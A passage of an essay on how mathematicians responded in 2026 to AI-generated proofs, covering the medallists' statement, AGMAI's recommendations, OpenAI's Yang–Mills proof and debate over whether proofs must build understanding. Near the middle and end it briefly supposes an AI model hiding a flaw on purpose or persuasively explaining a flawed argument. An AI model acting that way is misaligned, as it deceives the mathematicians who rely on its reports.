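On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists issued a joint statement, which Tao, one of the 25, posted on his blog (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They complain that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations. By "misalignment" they mean that companies and mathematicians have different goals, not that AI models deceive anyone. They call for urgent action but propose no specific rules. A week later, the statement had over 7,000 signatures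 (Proofs and Prompts, 2026, *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*).

AGMAI's recommendations, published on 29 September, are much more specific and address the companies directly. According to the group's own account, OpenAI approached some of its nine members about an advisory board, and they decided to form an independent, unpaid group instead. They ask companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. When a company does have a proof that nobody understands yet, they want it to:

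- write the proof in the style of an ordinary paper and cite related ideas, even if the model rediscovered them;
- deposit it in a repository that no AI company controls;
- name the model and publish the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and a summary of the model's reasoning;
- formalise the proof as far as possible, with a target file for Comparator and, ideally, data that match the written text to the formal version;
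- explain how it chose the problem and, for a large release, how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve;
- help pay for mathematicians to understand the result, and leave it to independent institutions to distribute the money.

The matching data might have revealed the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof much sooner. But only the company can vouch for the number of failures, and AGMAI can't enforce anything. Its members also work partly in private. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that, apart from confidentiality requirements, members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public.

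Members of the Association for Human Mathematics promise not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated text, including referee reports (*Members*). In early October the association had 808 members, of whom 532 had also promised not to use AI models in research. A paper by a member who keeps the promise should therefore have an author who can explain it, but this doesn't help anyone check the proofs that AI companies publish.

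The table shows what each response could guard against if people followed it.

| Response | Who has to act | Carelessness | Overload | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Authors, societies, funders, governments and companies | Yes, because a human answers for each paper | Partly, through better references and formal proofs | Only where there is a formal proof |
| ArXiv and journal rules | Authors | Yes | Hardly | No |
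| Medallists' statement | Everyone, but with no specific duties | No | Only by drawing attention to it | No |
| AGMAI | AI companies | Yes | Partly, through clearer papers and funding | Partly, through formal proofs with fixed targets |
| Association for Human Mathematics | Its members | Partly | Slightly, since members add no AI-written papers | No |

Neither the Leiden working group nor the medallists discuss a model that hides a flaw on purpose. There is little evidence that this happens, so other topics were more pressing for them.

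### The Yang–Mills proof that outsiders couldn't read

The Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory asks for a proof that the theory exists mathematically and that it predicts no massless particles. The proof that OpenAI withheld in October covers only the first part. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, its models wrote a proof by 9 September and finished formalising it on 16 October.

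When OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, it gave the proof to a committee led by David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics. Троицкий вариант's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) names the other members as Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe and Edward Witten had written the official description of the problem, so the committee was very well qualified.

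On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and released the formal proof, about a million lines of Lean. Its five members vouched for this proof, which anyone could now check, after checking that the formal statement matched the problem. They did not vouch for the 1,147-page written proof, which they withheld and "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

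The committee released the written proof about two weeks later, after what it called "a good deal of controversy". *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post by Peter Woit, a critic of hype in physics who blogs at Columbia University, reports the release and the committee's defence. The committee said it felt responsible for checking the claim before distributing it, because OpenAI had approached it with an important, unsolicited claim. Critics on Woit's blog reply that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the committee was only keeping others from challenging it. They have a point, because a private check can protect the public from a false claim only if the announcement also waits for the check.

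Secrecy also achieved little, since outsiders were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the Lean code within hours of its release, as Woit notes in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. But posting a proof openly doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had posted their own work on the same problem, including an existence proof that Woit describes as tens of thousands of unchecked pages.

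By December, nobody had to take the committee's word for the proof, and the main disagreement was about whether it solved the first part of the problem. Mint reports that the committee judged that it did. Woit disagrees, because he thinks OpenAI's proof is a "weak" proof of existence by compactness, which Jaffe and Witten explicitly excluded unless it also establishes properties of the theory it constructs. A compactness argument shows that a sequence of approximations has a limit without showing much about that limit. For instance, an infinite list of different numbers between 0 and 1 must crowd around at least one point, but this doesn't tell us where the point is or whether there is only one.

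Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", which leaves open whether it meets the conditions he and Jaffe set. Lean can't check that either. Someone who knows the physics has to compare the formal statement with the official description, and anyone can now try to do so. The same goes for OpenAI's claim to have constructed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of elementary particles. Woit objects that the construction lacks the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in that theory, and a kernel could accept every line of the construction even if its name was wrong.

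### Does a proof have to teach anyone anything?

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, not just when they prove theorems. He gave as a warning his own early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He had quickly proved many results, and other people soon began to leave the field. He concluded that he had given them answers when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves.

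The medallists' statement makes a similar argument about AI companies. Collas (2026) goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, arguing that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding and calling theorems and proofs the "residue" of that work.

A small example shows what these mathematicians value. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One can verify this by checking that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². One can also picture a square of dots, where each odd number adds an L-shaped border along two sides to make the next square. A reader who understands from this picture why the theorem is true may try the same thing with a cube and find a new theorem. The layers that turn each cube into the next contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots, which add up to 64, or 4³.

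But someone who knows only that the formula is true can still use it. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a verified proof of the hypothesis would establish all of them, even if nobody could explain the proof. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in one of the two responses in Proofs and Prompts that understanding matters, but that ideas of what counts as understanding or as a valid proof have always changed. He mentions the classification of finite simple groups, which no individual can fully absorb, and expects mathematicians to interpret AI proofs collectively too.

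Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists that AI companies don't put understanding first, but says that mathematicians haven't either. He thinks they have not nurtured students and ideas with the care the medallists' statement describes. If he is right, the medallists have a weaker claim to speak for an established practice, though this doesn't show that understanding matters less.

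In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem that he knew was true as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was finding the right concepts, and he never wrote out the hundreds of pages of details. He admits that readers "have to take my word for it". They may well be right to trust him, since he is an experienced mathematician, but they would have no such reason to believe an AI model that made the same claim. With a formal proof, they can be confident of the theorem without trusting anyone's insight.

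It seems sensible to accept a verified theorem as true before anyone understands its proof, as long as people have also checked the formal statement. Human understanding is most useful as a safeguard during that check. Woit's objection came from knowing what physicists want a theory to do, which the kernel doesn't take into account. Someone who explains a proof also has to restate its lemmas and try them in familiar cases, and may find that one of them is false or doesn't match its formal version. Afterwards, that person can answer questions about the proof.

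An explanation doesn't make a false step valid. Kempe's explanation convinced his readers, and a model trained to persuade may explain a bad argument in a way that makes it look better. If the producer supplies the explanation, it may also describe a different argument from the one Lean checked. A mathematician who writes her own explanation avoids some of these risks, but she can still miss a flaw that everyone else missed, and she needs much more time than Lean's kernel.

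A young mathematician who spends two years making the Navier–Stokes proof understandable may have no theorem of her own to show a hiring committee, so someone has to give her a reason to do that work. In the *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026), 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommended that formal proof should supplement existing practice, and that universities should change their incentives as the value of different kinds of scholarly work shifts.
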